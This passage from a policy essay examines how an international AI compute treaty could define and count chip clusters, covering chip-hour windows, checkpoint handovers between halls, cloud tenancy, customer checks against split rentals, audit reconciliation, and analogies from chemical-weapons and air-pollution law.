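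Counting by peak solves the timing problem, provided that someone records the allocation continuously. It also catches harmless bursts, such as the one-hour test in the table, which counts as a cluster of 12,000 chips even though it performs only about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of 10^25. A scheduler could even push a job over the threshold accidentally by assigning it a few hundred spare chips overnight. If the treaty ignored peaks shorter than an hour, an owner could run for 59 minutes, pause for one and start again, losing less than 2% of the time plus the time needed to save and reload the model.

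Averaging over the month benefits the owner because idle hours lower the count. The night run uses 12,000 chips for eight hours a day and none for the other 16, so it averages 4,000. The treaty could average only over the hours when the job is running, which gives 12,000. But the one-hour test would then also come to 12,000, so this method has the same drawback as a peak.

Chip-hours over a window are just the average multiplied by the number of hours. An average limit of 10,000 chips over 30 days is the same rule as a limit of 7.2 million chip-hours. The window becomes useful when the drafters keep the limit fixed and make the window longer. The smallest number of chips that can break the limit by running without a pause is:

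chips = limit in chip-hours ÷ (24 × days in the window)

A limit of 7.02 million chip-hours is equivalent to about 9,750 chips running continuously over a 30-day window, 3,250 over 90 days or 800 over a year. A 90-day window would therefore catch the night run, on its 74th day. By then the run would already have used 10^25 FLOP, so the treaty would need an earlier warning, for example at half the limit. Counting chip-hours over a window also doesn't limit how fast an owner uses them. An owner could use the whole allowance in 12 days on 24,000 chips, so the rule is closer to a limit on training runs than to a limit on clusters.

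The window should also roll forward every day rather than restart on a fixed date. American export rules briefly included a fixed window. According to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, exporters could send each recipient chips with a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, in as many shipments as they liked. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the allowance came to about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could have received 1,700 in late December and another 1,700 in early January. The same gap in a treaty would let an owner do half of a training run in the last weeks of one period and half in the first weeks of the next.

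### Handing a run to other chips

A checkpoint contains everything a run needs to continue elsewhere. Suppose Hall A trains a model for 12 days and saves a checkpoint, Hall B continues for 12 days, and Hall C finishes the run. The run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 37 days, and no more than 8,000 chips work on it at a time. Inspectors who visited all three halls at once would find one hall working on this model and two on something else.

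The halls can hand over a checkpoint without a fast link, so the fabric test doesn't detect the handover. If each parameter and its running averages take 14 bytes, the checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters is 1.4 terabytes. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s internet line takes about three hours, and a courier could also carry it on a disk.

The handover doesn't make the run any faster, since Hall A would have taken the same 37 days by itself. The owner gains because the handover splits the records, so that each hall's ledger shows only about 2.3 million chip-hours for the model, a third of the total.

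Handovers between time zones are worse. Three halls like Hall D, in Asia, Europe and America, could each use their 12,000 chips on the same run for eight hours a night and pass the checkpoint on in the morning. The run would always have 12,000 chips and would finish in 24 days, but each hall's reported average would be 4,000. Sending the checkpoint three times a day would require a faster line than 1 Gbit/s, but a single 400 Gbit/s channel could send it in half a minute.

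A treaty can deal with handovers by attaching the count to the model rather than the chips. Each checkpoint would carry a hash and a running total of chip-hours, and any job that started from it would add to that total. Drafters would have to decide when a model counts as a new one. If the total never reset, a university that spent an afternoon adapting DeepSeek-R1 would start with the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original, four times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans a run. Drafters could let a job start from zero if it used a published model and added only a small share of further training. But they would have to set that share, and an owner could reset the count by publishing a half-finished model.

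### How a cloud divides a hall

Hall D's 40 tenants share one building and one network, and the operator can separate them in three ways. It can rent whole servers to individual tenants or divide a server into virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers). It can also partition the network so that each tenant's machines exchange data only with one another. A large AI customer normally gets whole servers and a network partition because it wants the full speed of every chip.

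Individual chips rarely have several tenants at the same time, according to Heim and Egan (2023) in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department on whether to control access to IaaS, or rented computing capacity. An inspector can therefore assign nearly every chip-hour to one customer. Heim and Egan also noted that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed a cluster for that customer. They wrote during a chip shortage, so the figure may have changed, but a provider would almost certainly notice a customer who wanted 10,000 chips.

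Whether a partition divides one cluster into several is partly a legal question. The operator can remove a partition with a few commands, so it is weak evidence of what the hall could do next week. But a tenant with a three-year contract has a right to its machines, so the operator can't lawfully take them for its own run. Hall D would count as 40 clusters averaging 300 chips if the treaty relied on contracts, but as one cluster of 12,000 chips if it relied on what was physically possible.

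Contracts are weak protection against a state, which can order an operator to break them or compensate it for the damage. Many cloud contracts are also short, since customers can rent by the hour. A treaty could give a partition legal effect only if the operator had to notify inspectors before removing it or assigning more than a stated number of chips to one customer. It should also specify what happens when tenants connect their partitions. Clouds commonly let two customers link their private networks if both agree, so forty companies with 300 chips each could combine them into a single network.

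### Forty tenants, or one tenant with four providers

The reverse of Hall D is a tenant who rents from several companies. Suppose a developer rents 3,000 chips from each of four providers, 12,000 in all. The counting rules then give:

| Rule | Hall D with 40 tenants | Tenant with four providers |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location test | 12,000 | Four sites, each counted with the provider's other chips |
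| Fabric test, ignoring partitions | 12,000 | Four fabrics, each counted with the provider's other chips |
| Fabric test, with partitions as boundaries | 40 clusters, 300 chips on average | Four clusters of 3,000 |
| Job test | 600 | 12,000 if all the chips train one model |
| Count by customer | 40 customers, 300 chips on average | 12,000 |

The co-location and fabric tests overcount Hall D and fail to identify the developer as a customer with 12,000 chips. The job test gives the right answer in both cases, but only if whoever applies it can see all four providers' records and knows that the jobs belong together.

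A count by customer, which adds up everything one customer rents, is easier to carry out because it needs bills rather than evidence about what the chips compute. Heim and Egan would use total usage as a first filter, since a customer may spread its chip-hours over many jobs. No single job can use more than the total, so customers with small totals need no further checks. If a developer also owns chips, the treaty would have to count those too.

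### Who has to declare

Three parties may each have a claim to control a chip. The owner bought it and has the purchase records and serial numbers, but may be an investor who has never seen the hall. The operator runs the building and the scheduler, and knows which customer had which chips and when. The tenant decides what the chip computes, and only the tenant knows for certain that its job in Hall D is part of a larger run elsewhere.

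The duty to declare should therefore fall on whoever can know the facts that the treaty's test depends on. Under the co-location and fabric tests, this should be the operator, since it controls the building and the network. Under the job test, the tenant has to declare the run, because an operator that rents out 3,000 chips can't know about 9,000 others used in the same run. The operator can then confirm its own part. It can also enforce the rules, since a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, as Heim and Egan point out. A government has no such control over a chip exported with its permission.

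Resellers complicate this division. A company may rent 5,000 chips from Hall D's operator and sublet them to a hundred customers. The operator's ledger would show one tenant with 5,000 chips, but applying the job test would require the customers' names. A treaty could require every reseller to keep the same kind of ledger as an operator and give it to the company it rents from.

When the United States restricted rented computing in November 2026, it had to settle who is responsible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for exporting advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. If a data centre starts to do so after receiving the chips, the duty to get a licence falls on its owner, its operator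 "or other party making the transfer". This wording makes it hard for everyone to avoid responsibility, but it doesn't settle which of them must apply. In a treaty, the same wording could lead three parties to declare the same hall, or none to declare it if each relied on the others.

### Splitting work to stay under the line

In finance, "structuring" means dividing a large payment into smaller ones so that none reaches the amount a bank has to report. Heim and Egan use the word for spreading computing work over several providers for the same reason. The developer with four providers could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, and each provider would record about 1.76 million chip-hours, a quarter of the total.

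The parts can run in parallel or one after another. To run them in parallel, the developer needs low-communication training, and the providers could look for signs of it. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, and which addresses it uses. But they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, and the developer could hide the pattern by exchanging data less often. Running the parts one after another leaves even less evidence, because the developer moves only one checkpoint each time it changes provider.

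Heim and Egan propose customer checks modelled on those in banking. A provider would verify the identities of its large customers, their key staff and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company). It would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

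Warnings at one provider don't stop structuring by themselves. A customer who stays just below a given share of the threshold at every provider needs only a few of them to exceed the total:

| Warning level | Providers needed to pass the threshold unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |

Providers therefore have to compare their lists, which competitors are reluctant to do and antitrust law may forbid. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection. In a common version, each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other provider, which scrambles them again with its own key. The two keys give the same result in either order, so a customer on both lists gets the same code on both. Neither provider learns the names of customers that only the other one has.

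The basic method shows only that the two providers have a customer in common. To add up the chip-hours, they would need another step, such as sending the figures for shared customers to the treaty body. The identifiers also have to match exactly. A developer that rents through four shell companies produces four different codes unless the providers compare beneficial owners instead of company names.

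Heim and Egan also propose that the government collect regional totals for smaller customers every six months. A sudden rise in rentals just below the threshold could be a sign of structuring, though the totals wouldn't show who was responsible.

Ansari rates customer checks as feasible in the near term and straightforward within a single provider. But if one provider refuses a customer, the customer can go to several others, possibly in other countries. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with structuring.

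The cost of checking customers depends heavily on the threshold. Banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Heim and Egan expected checks on AI customers to cost much less, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect only customers who spent at least $350 million on a run, assuming $5 per H100-hour. At the same price, a run at 10^24 FLOP, the level the draft agreement bans, costs about $3.5 million, and one at 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, costs about $35,000. With thresholds this low, providers would have to check thousands of ordinary companies and laboratories.

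### Customer checks in American rules

For years, American export controls barely applied to rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent it in another country.

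In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that borrowed its definition of a cluster from Biden's order. According to the bureau's summary, the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and collect the kind of information that banks collect.

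The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposed the plan in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), arguing that it could draw resources away from work that stops cyberattacks. ITIF also doubted that the rule would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and went undiscovered for a long time. A state could evade a treaty in a similar way by secretly renting chips through a real company with real staff and a plausible reason for the order. The company would pass the checks. To stay under the threshold everywhere, the state would have to set up or recruit several such companies, which would add costs and give more people a chance to reveal the scheme.

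The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed only part of the basis for the rule, which also rested on an earlier order of 19 January 2021. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal.

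Newer rules reach cloud customers through chip export controls. In January 2026, the bureau began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must screen its own customers rigorously to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose parent companies are based there. Commerce gets these names without running an identification scheme for the whole cloud industry, but it gets them only for halls whose chips need an export licence.

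The November 2026 rule goes further and newly defines which chips count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to the capacity a data centre provides to companies based in China or the other listed countries. Capacity is counted together within a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which are sites whose network lets them pool resources, spread work and copy data so that they operate as one.

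This is close to a fabric test, but it concerns how the operator runs its sites and specifies no link speed. Many cloud companies run groups of data centres this way, so the wording probably covers them even when every customer's job stays inside one building. It is less clear whether it covers Halls A, B and C, which could train one model together without replicating any customer's data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether their capacity might count together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A treaty with similar wording would lead operators to reorganise in the same way.

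The rule also leaves two gaps that a treaty would have to close. TPP measures speed, so a customer with 700 H100s stays below the threshold however long it keeps them. In three years at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. And since capacity is added together only within linked data centres, a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and still stay below the threshold. The bureau requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but this doesn't show what a customer rents elsewhere. Data centres that already supplied such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so there is little experience yet of how well the rule works.

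Customer checks are also limited in a treaty. They help a government monitor its own cloud companies' customers, but a rival government has to worry that the customer is that government itself. A cloud company under state control could approve a false customer or leave one off the list, so outside inspectors need a way to verify the company's records.

### Balancing the chip-hours

The basic test is a reconciliation, the comparison that an accountant makes between a company's books and its bank balance. The operator of Hall D has to show what became of the 8.64 million chip-hours that its chips offer in 30 days. Its account might look like this:

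| Use in 30 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Tenants' jobs | 7,200,000 |
| Operator's tests and maintenance | 250,000 |
| Chips out for repair | 150,000 |
| Idle chips | 300,000 |
| Total accounted for | 7,900,000 |
| Unexplained | 740,000 |

The gap of 740,000 chip-hours is 8.6% of the total, equal to about 1,030 chips running all month or all 12,000 running for 62 hours. In those hours, H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just over the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans a run, so inspectors couldn't accept the account under that agreement. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, they might accept it and ask for better records, because a hidden run of that size would take over nine months at this rate.

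A monthly total doesn't show how many chips ran at the same time. Inspectors who balance the account separately for each of the 720 hours can distinguish 1,030 unexplained chips running around the clock from 12,000 running on three weekend nights. They can also calculate the peak, the average and the window count from the same records.

Inspectors' main source is the allocation ledger, which lists the chips that the scheduler gave to each tenant. They can compare it with contracts, which state what each tenant may use, though the two often differ for innocent reasons. A tenant who reserves 1,000 chips for a 30-day month pays for 720,000 chip-hours but might use only 500,000. If inspectors relied on contracts or invoices alone, the operator could secretly use the other 220,000 without creating a discrepancy in those records. Inspectors can also check the ledger against partition settings,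 since a job listed as using 600 chips shouldn't be on a partition with 3,000.

Some lines of the account are easier to fake than others. Inspectors can check a claim of broken chips by looking at the repair bench. A claim of idle chips is harder to check. If the operator reports 300,000 idle chip-hours, that equals about 417 chips idle for the month. Running them would add roughly 0.5 MW to a hall that draws about 14 MW, and ordinary changes in the tenants' work could hide that on the building's meter. Meters on individual rows of racks would make the claim much easier to check. If the jobs in the ledger add up to 9 million chip-hours, more than the declared chips could supply, the operator has either invented some jobs or failed to declare chips.

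An operator's account can balance even if one of the tenants listed in it is fake. Hall D has only 40 tenants, so inspectors could ask each one to confirm its hours, and honest tenants already have a reason to check their bills against their use. But a tenant colluding with the operator would confirm false hours. For large tenants, inspectors would therefore want to see payments from a real bank account and some evidence of a business that needs the chips.

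Finally, the inspectors have to combine the accounts of different operators, because the developer who uses four providers leaves no gap in any single operator's accounts.

### What tenants can keep private

Most of this evidence does not reveal the content of a tenant's work. Heim and Egan recommend relying on chip-hours, the type of chip and the way the chips are networked, all of which the provider knows from the order and the bill. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, where the hardware stops even the operator from seeing what a customer does, but the operator still knows how many chips the customer has and for how long. Heim and Egan warn that more intrusive rules would provoke the industry and push customers towards other providers.

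Chip-hours can still be sensitive, especially when the inspector works for a rival country. A ledger might show that a weapons laboratory had doubled its computing. Replacing names with codes hides customers less well in a small hall than in a large one. If a company has announced that it rents 600 chips in Hall D, and only one line of the ledger shows 600, the inspector can tell which line is the company's.

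The operator could instead show separate lines only for tenants with more than, say, 500 chips, and combine the rest into one line. This protects small customers, but a large customer could avoid having its own line by splitting its chips among shell companies. Forty shell companies with 300 chips each would be reported as one line of 12,000 chips.

Random checks can close much of that gap without exposing every tenant. A developer assembling 10,000 chips from tenancies of 300 would need 34 of Hall D's 40 tenants. If inspectors closely examined two tenants chosen at random, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 34, and the other 38 tenants would disclose nothing. If the developer spread the same 34 companies over a hundred such halls with 4,000 tenants in all, inspectors would have to examine about 340 tenants for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

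## Combining the tests in one treaty clause

With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the tests give conflicting results for each of the five holdings. In the fabric column, a link counts if it is faster than 100 Gbit/s.

| Holding | Same building | Same campus | Same fabric | Same job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls A and B | 8,000 each | 16,000 | 24,000, with Hall C | 24,000 during a joint run with Hall C, otherwise 8,000 each |
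| Hall C | 8,000 | 8,000 | 24,000, with A and B | 24,000 during a joint run, otherwise 8,000 |
| Hall D | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| Network E | 16 per site | 16 per site | 16 per site | 11,200 |

A treaty meant to limit large training runs should count Halls A, B and C as 24,000, because their owner can train one model on all of them at any time. It should count Network E as 11,200, because the network is already being used to train one model. Hall D should fall below the threshold while its 40 tenants stay and above it if the owner removes them. No column matches all of these results. The fabric test gives the right result for the three halls but not for Network E. The job test gives the right result for Hall D and Network E, but for the three halls only while they are training together.

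Drafters can combine the tests in at least four ways:

- Under an all-of rule, chips count together only if they share a campus, a fabric and a job.
- Under an any-of rule, sharing one of these is enough.
- Under a tiered rule, place determines which chips owners must declare, fabric determines which chips inspectors monitor, and the job determines what is allowed.
- Under a rebuttable presumption, co-located or linked chips count as one cluster unless the operator proves otherwise.

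The next table adds a building where fifteen unrelated companies keep 700 chips each on separate networks. Under the tiered rule assumed here, owners declare sites with more than 1,000 chips, inspectors monitor fabrics with more than 10,000, and any job using more than 10,000 needs approval.

| Rule | Halls A, B and C | Hall D | Network E | Shared building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-of | 16,000 while A and B share a job, otherwise 8,000 each | 600 | 16 per site | 700 per company |
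| Any-of | 24,000 | 12,000 | 11,200 | 10,500 |
| Tiered | Declared and monitored; a joint run needs approval | Declared and monitored; tenants' jobs go ahead | The run needs approval, but no site is declared or monitored | Declared only |
| Presumption | 24,000 unless the owner cuts the links to Hall C | 12,000 unless the operator proves its tenants are separate | 16 per site unless an inspector proves a joint run | 10,500 unless the companies prove they are separate |

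### "All" and "any"

As with Biden's order, an owner can escape a rule that requires every condition to be met by failing whichever one is easiest to fail. The owner of Halls A and B could unplug the fast links between them and exchange compressed updates over an ordinary line. The halls would still be training one model on one campus, but they would count as two separate clusters of 8,000 chips each.

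An any-of rule, like the one in the draft agreement, is much harder to avoid, because chips that share no place, no fast link and no job are not training anything together. The drawback is that the rule also covers Hall D and the shared building.

An any-of rule also needs a limit on chaining. Suppose one of Hall D's tenants adds its 300 chips to a run on Halls A, B and C. Those chips share a job with the three halls and a building with the other 39 tenants. If the conditions can be chained, all 36,000 chips become one cluster, although 11,700 of them have nothing to do with the run. The draft does not specify whether its conditions can be chained. Drafters could avoid the problem by counting separately under each test and using the highest result. Hall D would then count as 12,000 chips by place, and the run as 24,300 by job.

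A compromise is to count chips as one cluster if they meet any two of the three conditions. The companies in the shared building have only the place in common, so their chips would no longer be counted together. But Hall D would still count as 12,000 chips, because its chips share a campus and a fabric, and Network E would again fall outside the definition, because its sites share only a job.

### Declaring by place, monitoring by fabric, permitting by job

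The tiered rule matches the burden to the reliability of the test. An owner who declares a site unnecessarily only has to do some extra paperwork. Closing a business by mistake is far more serious, so the treaty bases that step on the test that comes closest to measuring the harm. The tiers also help inspectors, who can use the list of declared sites to decide which cables to examine, and then use the cables to decide which schedulers to audit.

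This approach is weak because a gap in one tier carries over into the next. Nobody declares Network E's sites, so nobody monitors them, and the ban on unapproved jobs covers them but can't be enforced in practice. The same happens if a state hides thirty sites of 500 chips each.

Low-communication training opens a second gap, in the middle tier. If the owner of the three halls replaced the fast links with ordinary internet lines, each hall would be a declared site of 8,000 chips on its own fabric, below the level for monitoring. The halls could then train one model together without being monitored. A treaty could close this gap by monitoring declared sites whenever one owner's sites together exceed 10,000 chips, but the owner might then register each hall under a different company.

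Scher and colleagues put nearly everything in one tier, since every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be declared and monitored. They consider phasing in declarations, with sites above 100,000 chips declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but it would also give states more time to hide chips. They would also let the treaty's technical body adapt its monitoring methods to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security.

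### Presuming that chips belong together

A presumption settles who has to prove what. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains several. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. It also presumes approval for chip sales between parties and denial for sales to outsiders. If inspectors cannot verify what a declared cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off. The draft's definition of a cluster contains no presumption, so an operator cannot argue that chips in one building are separate.

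Drafters of an exemption have to decide whether the operator must prove that its chips cannot work together or only that they do not. Hall D's operator could not meet the first standard, because it could give the whole hall to one job within a day. It could meet the second with an allocation ledger, confirmation from its tenants and readings from the inspectors' own instruments. Because that evidence describes past use, the exemption would have to expire after a few months, and lapse at once if the operator gave one customer more than an agreed number of chips.

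The proof is easy for the shared building, since its fifteen companies can show separate accounts and separate networks with no cables between them. The owner of Hall C could remove the equipment that links it to the campus, leaving clusters of 16,000 and 8,000. The owner could still train slowly across both clusters, so the treaty would also need a rule about jobs.

The presumption also determines what happens when the parties disagree. In the draft, the United States and China form the initial Executive Council, which can act only by consensus. If they cannot agree on whether Hall D's tenants are independent, the presumption keeps the hall counted at 12,000 chips and under inspection. Without it, the hall would count as 40 small clusters until the inspecting side showed that the tenants were not independent.

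None of this helps with Network E, whose sites share neither a place nor a fast link. Drafters could add another trigger, such as identical model parameters at two sites, but an inspector would first have to find the sites.

### "Plant site", "plant" and "unit"

Chemical weapons inspectors also deal with facilities inside facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* uses three nested terms:

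- A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more units.
- A plant site is the "local integration" of one or more plants under "one operational control", including shared infrastructure such as utilities, laboratories and warehouses.

The convention's terms are nested, so it can attach different duties to different levels. A state must declare a plant site if the whole site made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. For chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the threshold is 30 tonnes at a single plant. A compute treaty could similarly set one threshold for a hall and another for a campus. In the convention's terms, halls A and B would be two plants on one plant site, and a group of chips joined at full speed would be a unit.

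The analogy fails above the level of the campus. A plant site is local by definition, so no combination of the terms would join Hall C to the campus or Network E's sites to one another. It also fails at the level of the unit, where engineers cannot rearrange a chemical unit's vessels and pipes overnight but a scheduler can regroup 24,000 chips in minutes. The words "one operational control" would create a loophole, because an owner could put Halls A and B under separate operators. The tonnages refer to the previous year's output, which works for a factory but is too slow for a run that finishes in 12 days.

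The convention's rules on perimeters are easier to borrow. In a challenge inspection, one state demands access to a place it suspects and specifies the boundary of the area. The inspected state can propose an alternative boundary, and it negotiates the final one with the inspection team. This boundary is separate from the one in the inspected state's original declaration. If a compute treaty worked this way, an owner could declare less by drawing its campus boundary narrowly, but that would not determine where inspectors could go.

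### Adding up neighbouring factories

American air pollution law has a counting rule that resembles a cluster definition even more closely. A large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction can begin. For most industries, "large" means 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and for some listed ones 100 tons. A company could avoid the permit by building two small plants instead of one large one, so the rule adds plants together. Under eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, activities count as one source if they meet all of these conditions:

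- They belong to the same industrial group.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- They are under the control of the same person, or of persons under common control.

This is an all-of rule. Officials have argued for over forty years about whether "adjacent" depends on distance or on links. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the rule in 1980, it considered a test of how closely plants work together, but rejected it because it would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". A year later, the EPA used such a test anyway when it decided that two General Motors operations a mile apart were adjacent because they shared a production line and a dedicated railway.

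In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. The EPA followed the ruling only in the states under that court, until another court objected to criteria that differed by region. Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, then told EPA officials to consider only distance in every industry except oil and gas, because considering working relationships had reduced clarity and made the analysis burdensome. Idsal set no fixed distance and left state agencies free to decide otherwise.

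Under the 2019 reading, Halls A and B would probably be adjacent, but Hall C would not, however many fibres ran to it. Under the General Motors reading, the link would matter, though 900 km is a great deal more than a mile. (The EPA said in 1980 that it did not intend to join activities many miles apart along one pipeline.)

The EPA has a more exact rule for the oil and gas industry. Sites count as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile (402 metres) of each other and share equipment, such as storage tanks. The EPA added the second condition because unrelated wells often stand close together, as unrelated data halls do in a crowded district. The distance is measured between the centres of the equipment at each site. If the 400 metres between Halls A and B is measured that way, they are within the limit by two metres. They would exceed it if the 400 metres is the gap between their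 walls.

The EPA's experience suggests that the definition of a cluster should not rely on working relationships, at least when an agency has many cases to decide. A treaty body with a 10,000-chip threshold would have perhaps a few thousand sites to consider, so it could study the doubtful ones more closely.

The rule also has a useful way of measuring size. It counts a source's "potential to emit", the most it could emit given its design, rather than its actual emissions. An owner can lower the figure by accepting a federally enforceable limit, for example on operating hours. For emergency generators, EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* recommends assuming 500 hours a year, less than 6% of the time. A treaty could similarly count Hall D as 12,000 chips by default, and as fewer if the operator accepted an enforceable limit of, say, 1,000 chips per job.

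A hall that breaks its job limit for 24 days can finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can fine the owner afterwards, but the model will still exist, whereas breaking a pollution limit for a few weeks adds only a few weeks of pollution. Inspectors would therefore have to be able to enforce the limit as the job starts.

Pollution also differs from training because distance reduces its harm. Two small plants far apart put less smoke over any one town than a large plant would, so separating them partly serves the law's purpose. Two halls far apart can still train the same model. This difference may explain why American officials are relaxed about owners who arrange their sites to avoid the permit. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency's material explains how to keep nearby sites under common control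 from being counted together. This matters to developers because many now build their own power plants. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* points out that a data centre and its power plant may exceed the limit together when neither does alone.

### Who controls the chips

A clause on common control would stop an owner from dividing its chips among subsidiaries, but control is hard to define. The EPA once borrowed a definition from financial regulators, under which control is the power to direct an organisation's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. Over time, its officials also came to consider shared staff, shared equipment and whether one business depended on another.

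EPA (2018) narrowed this in a letter about a landfill in Pennsylvania that planned to pipe its gas to a separate company for processing. Neither company owned any of the other, and the landfill could burn the gas itself if the buyer stopped taking it. Under the older approach, their dependence on each other might have made them a single source. The agency instead asked whether one company could dictate decisions that affected the other's compliance with pollution rules, and agreed that the state could treat the two as separate.

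The equivalent for chips is the power to decide what they compute. By this standard, a developer that rents 3,000 chips from each of four providers controls 12,000, although it owns none. The landlord of the shared building controls no chips. Control of Network E is less clear, because its coordinator chooses the job but each volunteer can leave at any time.

Making common control an extra condition that inspectors have to prove is risky. In domestic law, two companies with different owners usually have different interests. In a treaty between rivals, however, the suspected cheat may be the state, which can put Hall A under one company and Hall B under another while directing both. If common control were sufficient by itself, all the chips of a global cloud company would count as one cluster. Common control works better as a reason to look at several sites together. Common ownership could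 then count as evidence that chips belong to the same cluster, but separate ownership would not be enough to prove that they don't.

### Splitting, moving and rewiring

Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". An inspector relying on these words would have to show a motive. The same sentence forbids changes meant to stop a set of chips from counting as a covered cluster, and this second ban applies even if the owner was not trying to escape monitoring. A university that openly sold five of its twenty H100s to get below the limit would seem to break the second ban.

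Neither part clearly covers an owner who never assembles a cluster. Someone who buys chips in batches of 15 and sends each batch to a different address has not disaggregated anything. Another provision in the draft partly deals with this. It forbids parties to keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the technical body demand consolidation. This helps because it applies however the owner has grouped the chips.

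Owners can also split a project over time by expanding a hall in steps that each look too small to matter. Pollution law has the same problem with factories. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) deals with aggregation, the question of which emissions increases count when an owner modifies an existing source. A treaty could add up all the chips that arrive at a site over, say, three years.

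As another protection, a treaty could make it harder for chips to stop counting as one cluster than to start. Idsal notes that the EPA has advised against dividing activities it had long treated as one source merely because the agency had reconsidered whether they were adjacent. Similarly, chips that had once counted as a cluster could remain one until inspectors confirmed a physical change, such as the removal of the links.

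Under the draft, the technical body must receive notice of every move of chips and approve it. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, so an owner cannot reduce a cluster's counted size by declaring half of its chips faulty. But the draft requires no notice for new cables. If owners had to give 14 days' notice of rewiring too, the other side would have at least 26 days before a newly linked Hall C could help the campus finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, and an unannounced link would itself be a violation.

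The duty could apply only when a software change would let one customer or one job use more chips than the threshold. It should not cover every software change, because cloud operators alter their network partitions all the time.

### Nvidia chips and Huawei chips

A threshold in H100-equivalents treats both main parties alike in one respect, since 10,000 units are the same peak capacity whoever made the chips. The evidence does not treat them alike, because the same capacity takes up different amounts of space, power and cabling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 are both on the draft's list of examples of covered clusters. Based on manufacturers' ratings and industry estimates from 2025, they compare roughly as follows:

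| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one system, in H100-equivalents | 182 | 303 |
| Racks per system | 1 | 16 |
| Power per system | 145 kW | 560 kW |
| Chips for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 4,000 | 12,700 |
| Racks for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 55 | 530 |
| Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 8 MW | 18.5 MW |

To match the Nvidia cluster's capacity, the Huawei cluster needs about three times as many chips, ten times as many racks and more than twice the power. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, so they would probably find the Huawei cluster and might miss the Nvidia one. China would have reason to object to a treaty that relied mainly on satellites. The United States might object to a boundary based on volume, like the one in its own export rules, because the denser Nvidia machines would fit inside it more easily.

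The fabric test is uneven too. The chips in the Nvidia system exchange data over copper inside one rack, where network taps are hard to install. Huawei's system joins its racks with optical links, which are easier to tap, so inspectors could collect more evidence about it than about Nvidia's. O'Gara and colleagues warn that verification hardware has to adapt to many chip designs and network layouts.

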